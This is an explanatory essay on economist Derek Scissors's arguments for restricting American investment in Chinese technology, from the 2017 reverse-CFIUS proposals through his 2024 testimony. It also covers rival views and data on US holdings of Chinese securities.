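# Derek Scissors's case for restricting US investment in Chinese technology

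## Derek Scissors and the idea of screening American investment abroad

Outbound investment is money that American people, firms or funds put into companies or assets in other countries. The United States has long controlled what its companies may sell to China, and it reviews Chinese purchases of American companies. Until recently it had no general system for checking American investment in China. The proposal to create one is informally called "reverse CFIUS", after the government committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Congress first debated the idea in 2017, President Biden adopted a version of it in Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, and the COINS Act put restrictions into statute in December 2025.

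Derek Scissors, an economist at the Washington research institute the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), has argued since 2018 for restricting US investment in Chinese technology. He argues that the US government defeats its own policy if it stops China from buying or importing a technology but lets Americans fund its development there.

### Scissors's career and his view of foreign investment

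Scissors studied economics at Michigan and Chicago and took a doctorate at Stanford. The House Financial Services Committee's *Evaluating CFIUS* (2018), the record of a hearing at which he testified, lists his earlier posts: he taught economics at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, worked for Intelligence Research, a London firm, and served in the Department of Defense as an officer for international economics and energy. He then worked on Asia at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, before moving to AEI, where he is a senior fellow. He is also chief economist of the China Beige Book, a firm that gathers its own data on the Chinese economy. When The Wire China, a business magazine, interviewed him around early 2022, he was a commissioner of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, but he has since left.

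Scissors owes much of his standing in Washington to the China Global Investment Tracker, a public dataset he began at the Heritage Foundation. It lists each Chinese investment and construction contract abroad worth $100 million or more since 2005, and had more than 2,700 entries by January 2018. Official Chinese statistics record money that passes through Hong Kong as invested there, so Hong Kong appears to receive more than half of China's foreign investment. The tracker instead assigns each deal to the country where the money ends up.

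Those numbers did not alarm Scissors at first. His 2011 Heritage paper, *Chinese Outward Investment: More Opportunity Than Danger*, put large Chinese investments in the United States since 2005, excluding bonds, at a little over $30 billion, a trivial sum for a $15 trillion economy. He wanted reviews of Chinese manufacturing deals to be quick and clear and normally end in approval, and he thought the best answer to China's growing commercial presence was to lower trade and investment barriers worldwide. Even then, he considered technology related to national security off limits.

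By 2018 he had become more worried. He dated the change to 2015, when Beijing announced "Made in China 2025", a plan that directed subsidies and the acquisition of foreign technology towards advanced sectors such as robotics. He still told the House committee that he liked foreign investment because it brings competition and jobs. Four years later he told The Wire China that he would not mind another $150 billion a year of American money going into Chinese consumer products. He therefore argues for restricting investment in particular technologies and leaving most investment in both directions alone.

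### What the older rules cover

Export controls ban the sale or transfer of listed technologies abroad, or require a licence for it. For example, an American maker of chipmaking equipment may need the Department of Commerce's permission to ship a machine to a Chinese factory.

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign purchases inside the country. President Ford created it in 1975, and a 1988 law gave the president power to block a deal that threatens national security. The Treasury leads it, and nine Cabinet members sit on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2017). It can examine any investment that gives a foreigner control of an American business, with no fixed percentage defining control. In 2017 the government used its blocking power to stop Canyon Bridge, a fund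 backed by Chinese state money, from buying the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor.

An American fund that buys into a Chinese chip designer falls outside both systems because it exports no goods and no foreigner acquires an American business. If the deal also transfers a listed technology, export controls apply to that part, but the money and any unlisted know-how can still go through.

How much this matters depends on the kind of investment, and four kinds come up repeatedly in the debate:

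- Direct investment means creating a new business abroad or taking a sizable stake in an existing one; American statistics draw the line at 10 percent of the voting shares. Example: an American electronics company builds a factory in Chengdu and sends its own engineers to start it up.
- Venture capital means buying part of a young private company, usually with some say in how it is run. Example: a California fund pays for a fifth of a robotics start-up in Shenzhen, and one of the fund's partners joins the board. (A stake of that size also counts as direct investment in the statistics.)
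- Portfolio investment means buying stocks or bonds without gaining a significant say. Example: a saver in Ohio buys a hundred shares in Alibaba.
- An index fund is a form of portfolio investment that buys whatever securities a published index contains. Example: a teacher's retirement plan holds an emerging-markets fund, and the fund holds Chinese companies because the index does.

Direct investment transfers the most know-how, since a factory comes with machines, processes and trained staff. Venture investors bring less engineering knowledge, but they offer advice, contacts and help with hiring. Portfolio investors bring only money, which often goes to another shareholder rather than to the company. Scissors accepts this distinction. In *In Need of Direction*, a November 2019 article for War on the Rocks, he wrote that portfolio investment, unlike direct investment, does not itself finance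 production but supports it by enriching the firms that receive it.

### The joint-venture clause of 2017 and 2018

The first reverse CFIUS proposal was a clause in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Senator John Cornyn of Texas and Representative Robert Pittenger of North Carolina, both Republicans, introduced in November 2017. The bill mainly widened CFIUS's powers over foreign investment in the United States, but it also covered certain joint ventures "either within or outside the U.S.," according to FindKnowDo's *House Subcommittee Evaluates CFIUS Operations and Authority*. The clause was aimed at American technology companies that contribute intellectual property and technical help to a foreign partner, so a purchase of Chinese shares would not have triggered it.

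The idea of screening American investment abroad had serious support. At a House hearing in April 2018, members worried that Chinese partners were forcing American companies to share know-how as a condition of joint ventures, according to Covington's *House Committee on Financial Services Considers Updates to CFIUS Reform Language* (2018). The National Law Review reported that Trump administration witnesses backed CFIUS review of overseas joint ventures.

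The objections were mostly practical. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, agreed that outward investment was an important route for technology transfer. But in his written statement to the House Financial Services Committee (2018), he warned that CFIUS handled 100 to 150 cases a year and that outward investment could raise the number to several thousand, each under foreign laws its staff did not know. He gave no calculation, and his figure seems to describe outward investment in general, a much larger category than the bill's. But CFIUS was already short of staff, and Rod Hunter, a lawyer who had managed CFIUS cases at the White House, put its current load higher, at about 240. Hunter agreed that technology transfer needed addressing but thought CFIUS was the wrong tool. He said that vetting licensing and joint development case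 by case might push American companies to move their research abroad, whereas export controls could set one rule for the whole economy. Representative Trey Hollingsworth of Indiana raised a similar worry about competitiveness, according to SIFMA's *CFIUS Hearing with House Financial Services Subcommittee*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association. The Treasury's witness replied that CFIUS could already look at outbound transactions and that its concern was ultimately national security.

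Representative Denny Heck asked Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former Director of National Intelligence, how much joint ventures in China had helped the Chinese military. Blair answered that most of the benefit had come from theft inside the United States, because American companies were careful about what they took to China. Heck asked Scissors whether he agreed, and Scissors said he did. His answer fits poorly with what he said three months later, though the question was about military equipment and he noted that he worked on the economic side.

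The opponents won, and the versions of the bill that cleared committee in both chambers in May 2018 no longer had the joint-venture language. This left outbound investment to export controls, as the American Action Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process* explains. Congress passed FIRRMA that August together with a new export control law, which told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed protection. The bargain depended on Commerce identifying them. In the interview of about 2022, Scissors said the department had taken several dozen actions on emerging technologies and none on foundational ones. He is a critic of the department, but if he was right, Commerce had put in place only part of the controls that Congress preferred to outbound review.

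### What Scissors asked for between 2018 and 2020

Scissors made no spoken request for limits on American investment in China at the January 2018 hearing. His earliest clear request in testimony from these years came on 26 April 2018, while the bill was still in committee. In *Chinese Technology Acquisition Is Not About Investing In the US* (2018), prepared for a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, he used the tracker to argue that Congress was looking in the wrong place. Technology made up only 5 percent of China's investment worldwide from 2005 to 2017. No Chinese technology purchase in the United States had reached $100 million since January 2017, yet Beijing had not given up its aims. It was getting technology through theft and through business deals outside the United States, especially in China. Stricter review at home would only move the rest of the problem abroad, so the United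 States could not control the problem, he wrote, "without restricting US investment in China". He also wanted the limits to cover joint projects with Chinese partners in third countries.

Scissors wanted review to extend beyond American territory, with the budget and staff to carry it out, and he preferred a law passed by Congress to an executive order. He did not specify which technologies or deal sizes the review should cover, or which agency should conduct it. His reasoning was still about know-how, close to that of Cornyn's clause. Such review was not yet his main demand. In July, in his opening statement for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *China's Predatory Trade and Investment Strategy* (2018), he recommended global financial sanctions on Chinese companies that had gained from stolen or coerced intellectual property.

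In the 2019 article, Scissors called it counterproductive to separate the two countries' technology sectors while still financing the Chinese one. American direct investment in China was falling by then, but portfolio investment had nearly doubled between the end of 2016 and June 2019, a rise of about $100 billion. Rules limited to factories and joint ventures would have missed that growth. Scissors noted that Washington was considering barring a single government financial institution from buying Chinese securities, and that the same restriction could extend to private investors and to direct investment.

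Two months later Scissors made this a formal recommendation. In *More Important than Financial Gain* (2020), testimony to the commission on which he later sat, he proposed that any American action to control technology for national security should include restrictions on both direct and portfolio investment. He also wanted brokers to attach a general warning to funds that might invest in Chinese companies that broke the law, and a complete ban on investing in companies that repeatedly stole intellectual property. He stated the principle most generally in *Limits are Overdue in the US-China Technology Relationship* (2020), his March testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Because capital is a partial substitute for technology, he argued, the government should match any limits on a technology, mild or sweeping, with limits on capital. He said it would be "self-defeating" to block the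 transfer of a technology while allowing unrestricted investment in China's efforts to develop it. He acknowledged that China could raise money in other rich countries, and wanted Washington to press its allies to restrict their investment too.

In testimony in January 2020, Scissors described American investment in China as not especially large, at about $210 billion in direct investment and $366 billion in securities, including Hong Kong. He thought the direct investment might be vital to China technologically, but not financially. This was a weak point in his argument, because cutting off small sums would do little harm to either Americans or China. He replied that China had wasted so much capital, and taken on so much debt, that it needed foreign money more than outsiders assumed. By December he was also citing a much larger figure of more than $900 billion.

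Yet his request that December was milder. In *Staying Ahead of a Slipping, Skittish China* (2020), testimony to a Senate Banking subcommittee, he asked the government first to find out who in China ended up with American money, then to judge the effect on competitiveness, and possibly to restrict flows in a few industries. He may not have changed his mind, since the hearing was about economic competition, where the case for limits is less direct than for military technology. But his request does show how little anyone had established about where the money went.

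### The proposals of 2021 and 2022

Cornyn tried again in May 2021, this time with Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat. Their National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have set up a new committee, separate from CFIUS, to review deals that moved important production or technical capability to countries such as China, and the president could have blocked them. The pandemic had exposed American dependence on foreign suppliers, and the bill covered supply chains for goods such as medicines as well as advanced technology. The House passed a version in February 2022 as part of a larger competition bill. Business groups objected, as Kennedy had in 2018, that it would catch much ordinary commerce, and the bill's broader scope made the objection stronger. Negotiators left the measure out of the CHIPS and Science Act, the semiconductor subsidy law Congress passed that summer.

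Meanwhile, the White House was working on something narrower. In a July 2021 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the administration was studying outbound investment that could get around the spirit of export controls or strengthen the technology of America's competitors. This approach was much closer to Scissors's March 2020 principle than the Cornyn-Casey bill was, because it started from the technologies the government already wanted to protect. But Sullivan offered no list of sectors or legal text, and the administration took two more years to settle on an order.

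In September 2022, Cornyn and Casey argued for their bill at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on outbound investment. The senators were considering whether to screen supply chains broadly or cover only a short list of sensitive technologies, and they passed neither option that year. Also in September, a bipartisan group in Congress that included Cornyn and Casey urged the president to act on his own authority. He did so in August 2023 by executive order, which Scissors had told Congress in 2018 was the inferior route.

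## Why he says American money should not fund Chinese technology

Scissors returned to the subject on 23 May 2024, at a hearing of the commission on which he had once sat. President Biden had signed his executive order nine months earlier, but no rules were yet in force. Scissors (2024), in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, argued in three steps:

1. Some technologies are too risky to let China import them or buy the American companies that own them.
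2. American money can help China develop the same technologies for itself.
3. Leaving that money unrestricted therefore undoes part of what export controls and CFIUS achieve.

Congress and several presidents had already accepted the first step by creating those controls, so he spent little time on it. A year earlier, he had turned the conclusion into a simple rule, telling a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that the United States should not permit investment in technologies that China could not acquire by investing in America (Scissors, 2023). The government would only have to treat outbound investment as it already treats Chinese acquisitions, without deciding again which technologies are dangerous.

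Another witness at the 2023 hearing, Alon Raphael, gave him an example. Raphael runs FemtoMetrix, a small California company that makes inspection tools for chip factories. He said three former employees had taken thousands of files to China and founded a competitor, Weichong Semiconductor, and that FemtoMetrix was suing them in federal court. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression* (2023), Scissors pointed out that Americans could still invest freely in Weichong during the lawsuit, and that nobody would warn them about the accusation. He gave no evidence that any American had invested in Weichong.

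Scissors's main example in 2024 was the semiconductor industry. American taxpayers subsidise chip factories at home under the CHIPS and Science Act, while American companies invest in chip production in China and American investors buy shares in state-backed Chinese chipmakers. The factories in the two countries compete, so Americans are funding both sides. Scissors predicted that when the Commerce Department asked Congress for more subsidies in 2025, the Treasury would have no data on how much American money was supporting the Chinese competition.

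He also told the commission that there were "no restrictions at all" on American money helping China win. This was an exaggeration. In a statement for the same hearing, Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who studies investment policy at Indiana University, mentioned that the CHIPS Act has "guardrails" that limit how far companies taking its subsidies can expand in China (Bauerle Danzman, 2024). The most glaring version of Scissors's example, a company that takes the subsidy and then builds a large new plant in China, was therefore already restricted. Bauerle Danzman also described a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy.

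But under these limits, a chip company that took no subsidy could still expand in China, and a venture fund could still buy into a private Chinese chip designer. No rule then in force barred Americans from investing in a Chinese company on the basis of the technology it was developing. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) investigated five American venture capital firms. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the firms had invested more than $1 billion in more than 150 Chinese semiconductor companies, including tens of millions of dollars in companies that the Chinese government also subsidised.

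### Would other investors replace the money?

Most of the dispute concerns the second step. If a Chinese fund replaces an American fund that pulls out of a Chinese company, the American fund loses a profit and China loses nothing. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), testified alongside Scissors and also wanted to ban some technology investment. But in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* (2024), she wrote that China had ample capital from domestic and foreign sources, so limiting broad flows of money would probably achieve little. Bauerle Danzman noted that stock markets outside the United States were worth about $62.8 trillion.

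Scissors told the commissioners that Kilcrease was "completely wrong" about this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024) records his reasons. China can find money for its first priority, he said, although it wastes a lot even there, as it had in semiconductors. It cannot so easily fund its fifteenth, because of the debts he had pointed to in 2020. American financial firms, he added, tell their clients that they can make money in China because local investors allocate capital badly. If so, American investors will find promising companies that Chinese investors have missed, which makes American money worth more to Chinese technology than the same amount of Chinese money.

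Research on Chinese state finance offers some support for this. In testimony to the same commission three months earlier, Ngor Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the "guidance funds" through which Chinese governments steer capital into favoured industries (Luong, 2024). The state typically puts up 20 to 30 percent of a fund's target and tries to attract the rest. Luong reported corruption, waste and poor coordination. Many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. The amount guidance funds raised fell by 35 percent in 2022, as local governments struggled with debt.

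Other foreign investors would also find it hard to fill the gap. According to Bauerle Danzman, the United States supplies more than half of foreign direct investment in China, and an even larger share of the small amount that goes into technologies important to national security. Her figures come from deal data, which leave out newly built factories. If so, investors from all other countries would together have to more than double their investment to replace American money. But Chinese investors, whom these figures exclude, are the likelier replacement, and in AI they were already the main source of funds.

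#### The $40 billion figure

People who want restrictions often say that Americans put $40 billion into Chinese AI companies. The number comes from a 2023 CSET study by Luong and Emily Weinstein, which used the business database Crunchbase. The study found 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 in which at least one American investor took part. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 Chinese companies, or 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

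The $40.2 billion is the total value of the deals, including what Chinese and other foreign investors contributed. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million funding round, the whole $100 million counted. CSET said it did not know how much of the total was American, so the figure is an upper limit on American money in the deals it observed, and the true amount could be far lower. Americans took part in 17 percent of all deals, and those deals accounted for 37 percent of the money, probably in part because large rounds have many investors and so are more likely to include an American.

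KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* soon dropped the distinction, reporting that Americans had "funneled" more than $40 billion into the companies. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) gave an almost identical sum, $40.29 billion, as funding from 243 American investors. That figure covers 760 deals from 2015 to 2023, so it is not simply CSET's number repeated, but it may have the same flaw.

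#### State money since 2024

More recent evidence is mixed. Fortune (2026), using data from the research firm PitchBook, reported that investors linked to the Chinese government took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. In spring 2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company that had refused outside money for years, took its first outside investment from a state chip fund. State money has replaced private money for the favoured companies, but it has not restored total investment. Chinese AI deals have totalled only $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of the $23.3 billion raised in 2021.

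American restrictions cannot explain most of that fall, since they took effect only in January 2025. Bauerle Danzman found that American investment in Chinese companies had already fallen to 30 percent of its 2021 value by 2023, which she attributed to American policy changes and Beijing's crackdown on its own technology industry. In April 2026, according to Fortune, Chinese planners told the AI companies Moonshot and StepFun and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, not to accept American capital without permission. Beijing would be unlikely to do this if it thought those companies depended on American investors.

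Scissors accepted that China can fund its top priorities, but he told the commission that the technologies Americans fear most were not among them, because the Party cared first about keeping control at home. AI and advanced chips now look very much like top priorities. A ban is therefore least likely to deny China money in the industries where Washington most wants it to work. His argument is more convincing for second-tier companies, which American investors might spot and state funds might ignore.

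Aaron Friedberg, one of the commissioners, suggested that if a shortage of money forces China to make hard choices, the United States might do better to limit capital to China in general than to track where each dollar goes. Scissors had argued that American money relieves China's debt problem and lets it pay for more projects. By that reasoning, even American money for a shoe factory helps Chinese technology, because it frees Chinese money for chips. But Scissors answered that trying to cover everything at once would probably let the riskiest investments through, and he had earlier said he would welcome more American money in Chinese consumer goods. His position is workable as policy, but it means accepting that some American money will help Chinese technology indirectly.

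### Money and know-how

Kilcrease thought the real danger was "smart money", her term for investment that also brings management skill or other expertise. In her example, export controls can block the technical knowledge a chip factory needs, but its managers must also run complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and survive in a brutal market. American firms are very good at this, and export licences do not cover these management skills.

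An American investor's name can also help a young company, and the CSET study found that 91 percent of the American deals in its data were at the venture capital stage. Luong said that when Intel's investment arm backed a Chinese AI chip company, the deal raised the company's profile, and a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai then invested too. So American money can attract Chinese state money as well as compete with it. Weinstein told KrASIA that Chinese AI companies would find funding with or without Americans, and that they benefited more from being able to say Intel had backed them.

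If this is right, a narrower rule would do. Bauerle Danzman proposed to cover an investment if the American investor did any of the following:

- took part in substantive decisions about the company;
- provided services such as management expertise;
- held more than a fixed percentage that counts as control;
- received certain management or governance rights short of control.

An ordinary purchase of shares on a stock exchange would meet none of these conditions.

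Scissors accepted that direct investment matters more, dollar for dollar, but he objected to leaving portfolio investment out because the sums are much larger. He told the commission that in some years the change in American holdings of Chinese securities might be 50 or even 200 times the change in direct investment. He also said he did not want American investors to find "diamonds in the rough" among China's mid-sized chip and AI companies and fund them.

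That last point is a good one, but it partly supports Kilcrease, because picking out an overlooked company takes know-how. The point applies to a venture capitalist or a fund manager who studies Chinese companies closely, but much less to an index fund. Scissors needs a separate argument for restricting index-fund money, and the amount of it does not show whether China could get it elsewhere.

Kilcrease and Scissors were closer on policy than their exchange suggested. Kilcrease also wanted the government to collect reports on passive investments, at least at first, and to ban all investment in companies on an expanded version of the Treasury's military-industrial list. She told the commission that she and Scissors disagreed partly about priorities, since the government could not deal with everything at once.

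### Information and lost sales

Scissors called it absurd to defend American investment, as some people do, on the grounds that it lets Americans see what Chinese companies are inventing. Companies do not invest in order to inform their government, he wrote, and would not share what they learned unless the law compelled them. If the law did compel them, Beijing would respond. At the hearing he also doubted that investors learn much, because Chinese companies hide things even from their own government. He added that if a view of Chinese innovation were worth so much, the United States could get the best view by giving China its technology.

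Scissors answered only the version of the argument about what the government learns. An American company may also learn from a Chinese partner and become more competitive. Kilcrease had no doubt that investors get some such benefit, but she opposed the investments because she thought the help to Chinese development outweighed it. Her answer is more persuasive than his, although neither of them tried to measure the benefit or the help to China.

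Scissors took the cost to American businesses in China more seriously. The Chinese subsidiaries of American companies sell far more each year than their parents invest, so a small cut in investment now could lead to substantial lost sales later. He replied that Beijing intends to replace these companies with Chinese ones anyway. He was certain that it would succeed in semiconductors, where he thought new American investment could fall to zero by 2027 as Chinese factories produced more than the market could absorb. American companies would then be welcome only if they handed over advanced technology or made goods purely for export to the United States.

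He offered no figures for how quickly this would happen outside semiconductors. If American investment is about to disappear anyway, a ban will do little harm, but it will also prevent little investment. It would still matter for companies that chose to stay by handing over technology, whose investments he most wants to stop. He wrote less about lost investment returns, which he considered trivial for the country as a whole.

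### Restricting technologies or named companies

Scissors wants to restrict investment in types of technology rather than in particular companies. In his view, the problem comes from the Communist Party's goals, which the state can impose on any firm. A private Chinese company cannot promise to be a safe partner, because it cannot refuse to deal with a state enterprise that works on something dangerous. If Washington bans investment in one chip designer, the state can also move its engineers and patents to a new company that is on no list, and Americans can invest there until officials notice. A ban on investment in that type of chip would cover the new company from its first day.

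Representative Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred to target companies. In November 2023 he and his subcommittee chairs urged the armed services committees to reject a "misguided" outbound investment regime and rely on sanctions and export controls, according to the title of a press release cited in the commission's hearing record. His committee advanced a bill based on traditional sanctions tools.

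Supporters of company lists point out that a ban on American investment in a technology leaves investors from other countries free to replace the Americans. But if the Treasury puts a Chinese company on its main sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, it freezes the company's assets under American jurisdiction and makes foreign banks and investors wary of dealing with it. A list is also easier to follow than a technology ban, since an investor only has to check a name.

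Bauerle Danzman nevertheless thought that sanctions should not be the main tool. Heavy use of them encourages other countries to avoid the dollar, which weakens American sanctions. The government also needs substantial evidence to list a company, and the company can sue. This makes lists especially likely to miss start-ups, whose technology may not yet have a proven military use. She and Kilcrease both favoured restrictions by technology, with a list of companies as a supplement.

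Scissors was more hostile to lists, especially the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply. He told the commissioners that about 75 percent of these licence applications succeed. He thought it made little sense to stop Americans from investing in a company while still letting them sell it technology, and wanted to close that gap first.

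Scissors's own approach has a practical weakness, because investors must work out what a company is actually doing. He had little sympathy for this complaint, saying that financial firms could hardly ask clients for $10 billion and then claim not to know where it was going. That is fair for a large investment in an established business, but companies also change. Bauerle Danzman gave the example of an American who buys a small stake in a company that makes facial recognition software for shops and offices. The company later starts selling to the Chinese government for surveillance. The investor broke no rule at the time and has no power to stop the change. A technology-based restriction needs an explicit provision for such cases, and Scissors did not propose one.

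### The rules he proposed

Scissors ended his written testimony with seven recommendations to Congress. The first two were about collecting better data, and the other five set out the restrictions.

Third, he recommended that Congress write a list of three to six critical sectors into law and review it every two to four years. The law would ban all American investment in those sectors that might assist China, wherever the companies were located. An American could not avoid the ban by funding a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore, for instance. He wanted a short list because earlier attempts had grown out of control as members of Congress added industries they cared about. For the same reason, he wanted to leave general supply chains out of the first law, although he now considered them the biggest economic issue between the two countries.

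When Commissioner Kimberly Glas asked how Congress should choose which sectors to restrict, Scissors said he would dodge the question because he had changed his mind in the previous five years. Congress had once been obsessed with 5G telephone networks, he said, and he had overlooked biotechnology. He would start by asking the Defense Department for the four to six things that worried it most, and he wanted precise answers, such as particular capabilities of AI rather than AI as a whole. His answer is candid and explains why he wants regular reviews, but it leaves to others a choice that largely determines what a ban costs and whom it affects.

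His fourth recommendation was that, if Congress could not agree on a list, it should base the ban on decisions the government had already made. The ban would cover every activity for which officials had denied an export licence in the past five years or CFIUS had barred foreign investment in the past ten. This follows directly from his principle of consistency, but it could be hard to apply, since officials sometimes refuse a licence because of the buyer, not the product. A ban based on such a refusal might cover fairly ordinary technology. Kilcrease's alternative was to copy the technical thresholds in export controls, so that an investor would know, for example, that chips below 14 nanometres were off limits.

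Scissors's fifth recommendation was to make it a crime to evade the ban deliberately, whatever the nationality of the people or companies involved. He did not want to punish a first accidental violation, but for repeated ones he proposed a fine equal to the value of the largest illegal transaction. He told the commission that investors would otherwise treat penalties as a cost of business, since someone who put $1 billion into China might make $300 million in the first year. Under his formula, the fine would be $1 billion. For Chinese companies that repeatedly misrepresented themselves, he suggested the Specially Designated Nationals list, so he accepted sanctions on named companies as a way to enforce a technology ban.

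Scissors would allow licensing instead of outright bans only if the Defense Department ran it. He distrusted the Treasury, which he accused of stalling under both Trump and Biden, and thought Defense would keep the focus on national security. Kilcrease preferred the Treasury because it already tracks international money flows and enforces sanctions. Her case is stronger on enforcement, but his concern was that an agency that favors open capital markets might not use its powers.

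There was much less disagreement about whether to use bans or licences. Scissors had asked for review of American investment abroad in 2018, and he still defended CFIUS as a success, but he told the commissioners that he wanted clear prohibitions on fewer things rather than simply applying CFIUS's model to outbound investment. Kilcrease called case-by-case screening cumbersome and unnecessary. Bauerle Danzman explained that it would be harder than CFIUS's existing work because American officials know much less about businesses in China than about businesses at home, and have less power to make them answer questions.

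Finally, he recommended giving enough money and staff to whichever agency took charge. He noted that simple bans need fewer people than a licensing system, but still need some. Kilcrease added that the staff would need financial intelligence and access to commercial databases to check what investors told them.

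## American holdings of Chinese stocks and bonds, including index funds

Scissors thinks the debate over American money in China should focus on stocks and bonds, because Americans have far more money in them than in the factories, joint ventures and venture capital that most of the debate has been about. In his May 2024 testimony, he put American direct investment in mainland China at $126 billion at the end of 2022, or $215 billion with Hong Kong. Americans held $910 billion of Chinese and Hong Kong securities on the same date.

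The securities holdings also change much faster than direct investment. They rose from $516 billion at the end of 2016 to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2020, then fell to $1.17 trillion in 2021 and $910 billion in 2022. The largest annual increase in direct investment was $24 billion, in 2008. Scissors (2023) reports in *Less American Money in China, for Now*, a post for AEI, that direct investment grew by only about $49 billion in the six years to 2022.

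The two figures are not fully comparable, because the securities figure includes money invested in China through offshore centres and the direct investment figure does not. Official statistics put nearly $700 billion of American direct investment in Caribbean islands, and Scissors acknowledged that some of it may really be in China. But direct investment in China would equal the securities holdings only if almost all of that $700 billion were there.

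### Tracing money through the Cayman Islands

The U.S. Treasury (2026) counted $3.07 trillion in American holdings of Cayman Islands securities at the end of 2025, more than for any other foreign country. It counted $318 billion for mainland China and $119 billion for Hong Kong. The Treasury lists each security under the place where its issuer is legally based, and many large Chinese companies are legally based in the Caymans.

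Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in industries such as technology. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2023), in *China in Tax Havens*, explain how companies get around this. The owners set up a shell company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares on a foreign stock exchange such as New York's. The shell signs contracts that give it control of the operating company in China and a claim on its profits. An American who buys the shares therefore owns part of the shell but no part of the Chinese business.

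To see past the shells, Scissors relies on three Federal Reserve economists. Bertaut, Bressler and Curcuru (2019), in *Globalization and the Geography of Capital Flows*, reassign the Treasury's data security by security:

1. They start with each security and the legal home of its issuer. Alibaba's shares begin under the Cayman Islands.
2. For ordinary shares, they mainly use the country to which MSCI, a New York company that compiles stock indexes, assigns the company. If MSCI does not cover it, they use the main location of its operations. Alibaba's shares move to China.
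3. For corporate bonds, they look up the ultimate parent company. If a Chinese state company borrows through a subsidiary in the British Virgin Islands, the bond moves to China.
4. For shares in offshore investment funds, they estimate what the funds own from data on the foreign holdings of places such as Ireland and Luxembourg.
5. They add up the results by country.

For 2017, this reclassification assigned $3.5 trillion of Americans' $12 trillion in long-term foreign securities to different countries. More than $2 trillion of that was exposure to the United States itself, partly through American companies that had moved their legal home to Ireland. Scissors found the same pattern in the 2022 data, with the United States first and China second.

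The figures show how much Americans have at stake in Chinese companies, at current prices. Scissors describes them as showing where the money goes, which is not quite right. If a saver in Ohio buys Alibaba shares from a Dutch pension fund, American holdings of Chinese securities rise, but the cash goes to the Netherlands.

The method probably also explains why Scissors's figure for American holdings of Chinese securities rose from $366 billion in January 2020 to more than $900 billion that December. Growth within a year is unlikely to account for most of the increase, and he seems to have switched from the Treasury's count to the Federal Reserve's.

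*US-China Financial Investment* (Lysenko, Witzke and colleagues, 2021), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, also supports the larger number. Its estimate builds on the Federal Reserve work and adjusts for recent price changes and hidden offshore accounts. The resulting range for the end of 2020 is lower than Scissors's total, perhaps because he included Hong Kong companies.

Newer figures mostly leave out the offshore listings. Examples are the count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and China* (2024) and a monthly series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of All Foreign Long-Term Securities*. Cavani, Clayton and colleagues' *American Investment in Chinese Renminbi* (2026) covers only bonds in China's currency.

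| Source | Date | What it counts | Amount | Includes offshore listings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, from Federal Reserve data | End of 2020 | China and Hong Kong | $1.4 trillion | Yes |
| Lysenko and colleagues | End of 2020 | Chinese issuers | $970 billion to $1.2 trillion | Yes |
| Scissors, from Federal Reserve data | End of 2022 | China and Hong Kong | $910 billion | Yes |
| Congressional Research Service | September 2024 | Mainland and Hong Kong | $361 billion | No |
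| Cavani and colleagues | End of 2024 | Renminbi bonds held by US funds | About $10 billion | No |
| U.S. Treasury | End of 2025 | Mainland and Hong Kong | $437 billion | No |
| FRED | April 2026 | Mainland, long-term securities | $368 billion | No |

American holdings of mainland Chinese securities have been growing again. They were worth $240 billion at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury, and had risen by more than half by April 2026. But American funds halved their holdings of renminbi bonds between 2021 and 2024. These figures don't reliably update Scissors's total, because mainland securities made up about 20 percent of it in 2020 and 27 percent in 2022.

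### New money or higher prices?

American holdings can grow because investors buy more or because the shares they already own rise in price. Scissors acknowledged the effect of prices, noting that Alibaba had lost $570 billion of market value after Chinese regulators targeted it, but he concluded that prices could not explain the overall swings. The Shanghai Composite, the main index of shares listed in Shanghai, rose barely 10 percent between the end of 2016 and the end of 2020, while American holdings rose 166 percent. In the next two years the index fell 11 percent and the holdings fell 34 percent. He argued that Americans must therefore have sent large sums to China and then withdrawn them.

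The Shanghai index is a poor guide to what Americans owned because it excludes the Chinese technology giants Alibaba, which trades in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent, which trades in Hong Kong. Clayton and colleagues found that about 70 percent of portfolio investment in Chinese shares by investors from eight economies, including the United States, went through affiliates in tax havens at the end of 2020.

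Scissors's inference holds up well for securities issued on the mainland, at least for the rise in holdings. In the FRED series, American holdings of these securities grew from $104 billion at the end of 2016 to $286 billion at the end of 2020. This 176 percent increase is far more than the Shanghai index can account for. Investors also had an obvious reason to put in new money, because MSCI began adding shares listed in mainland China to its emerging-market indexes in 2018. Lysenko and colleagues report that American pension funds and other large investors then bought more of these shares. But in the two years after 2020, American holdings of mainland securities fell by only 14 percent, about as much as the index.

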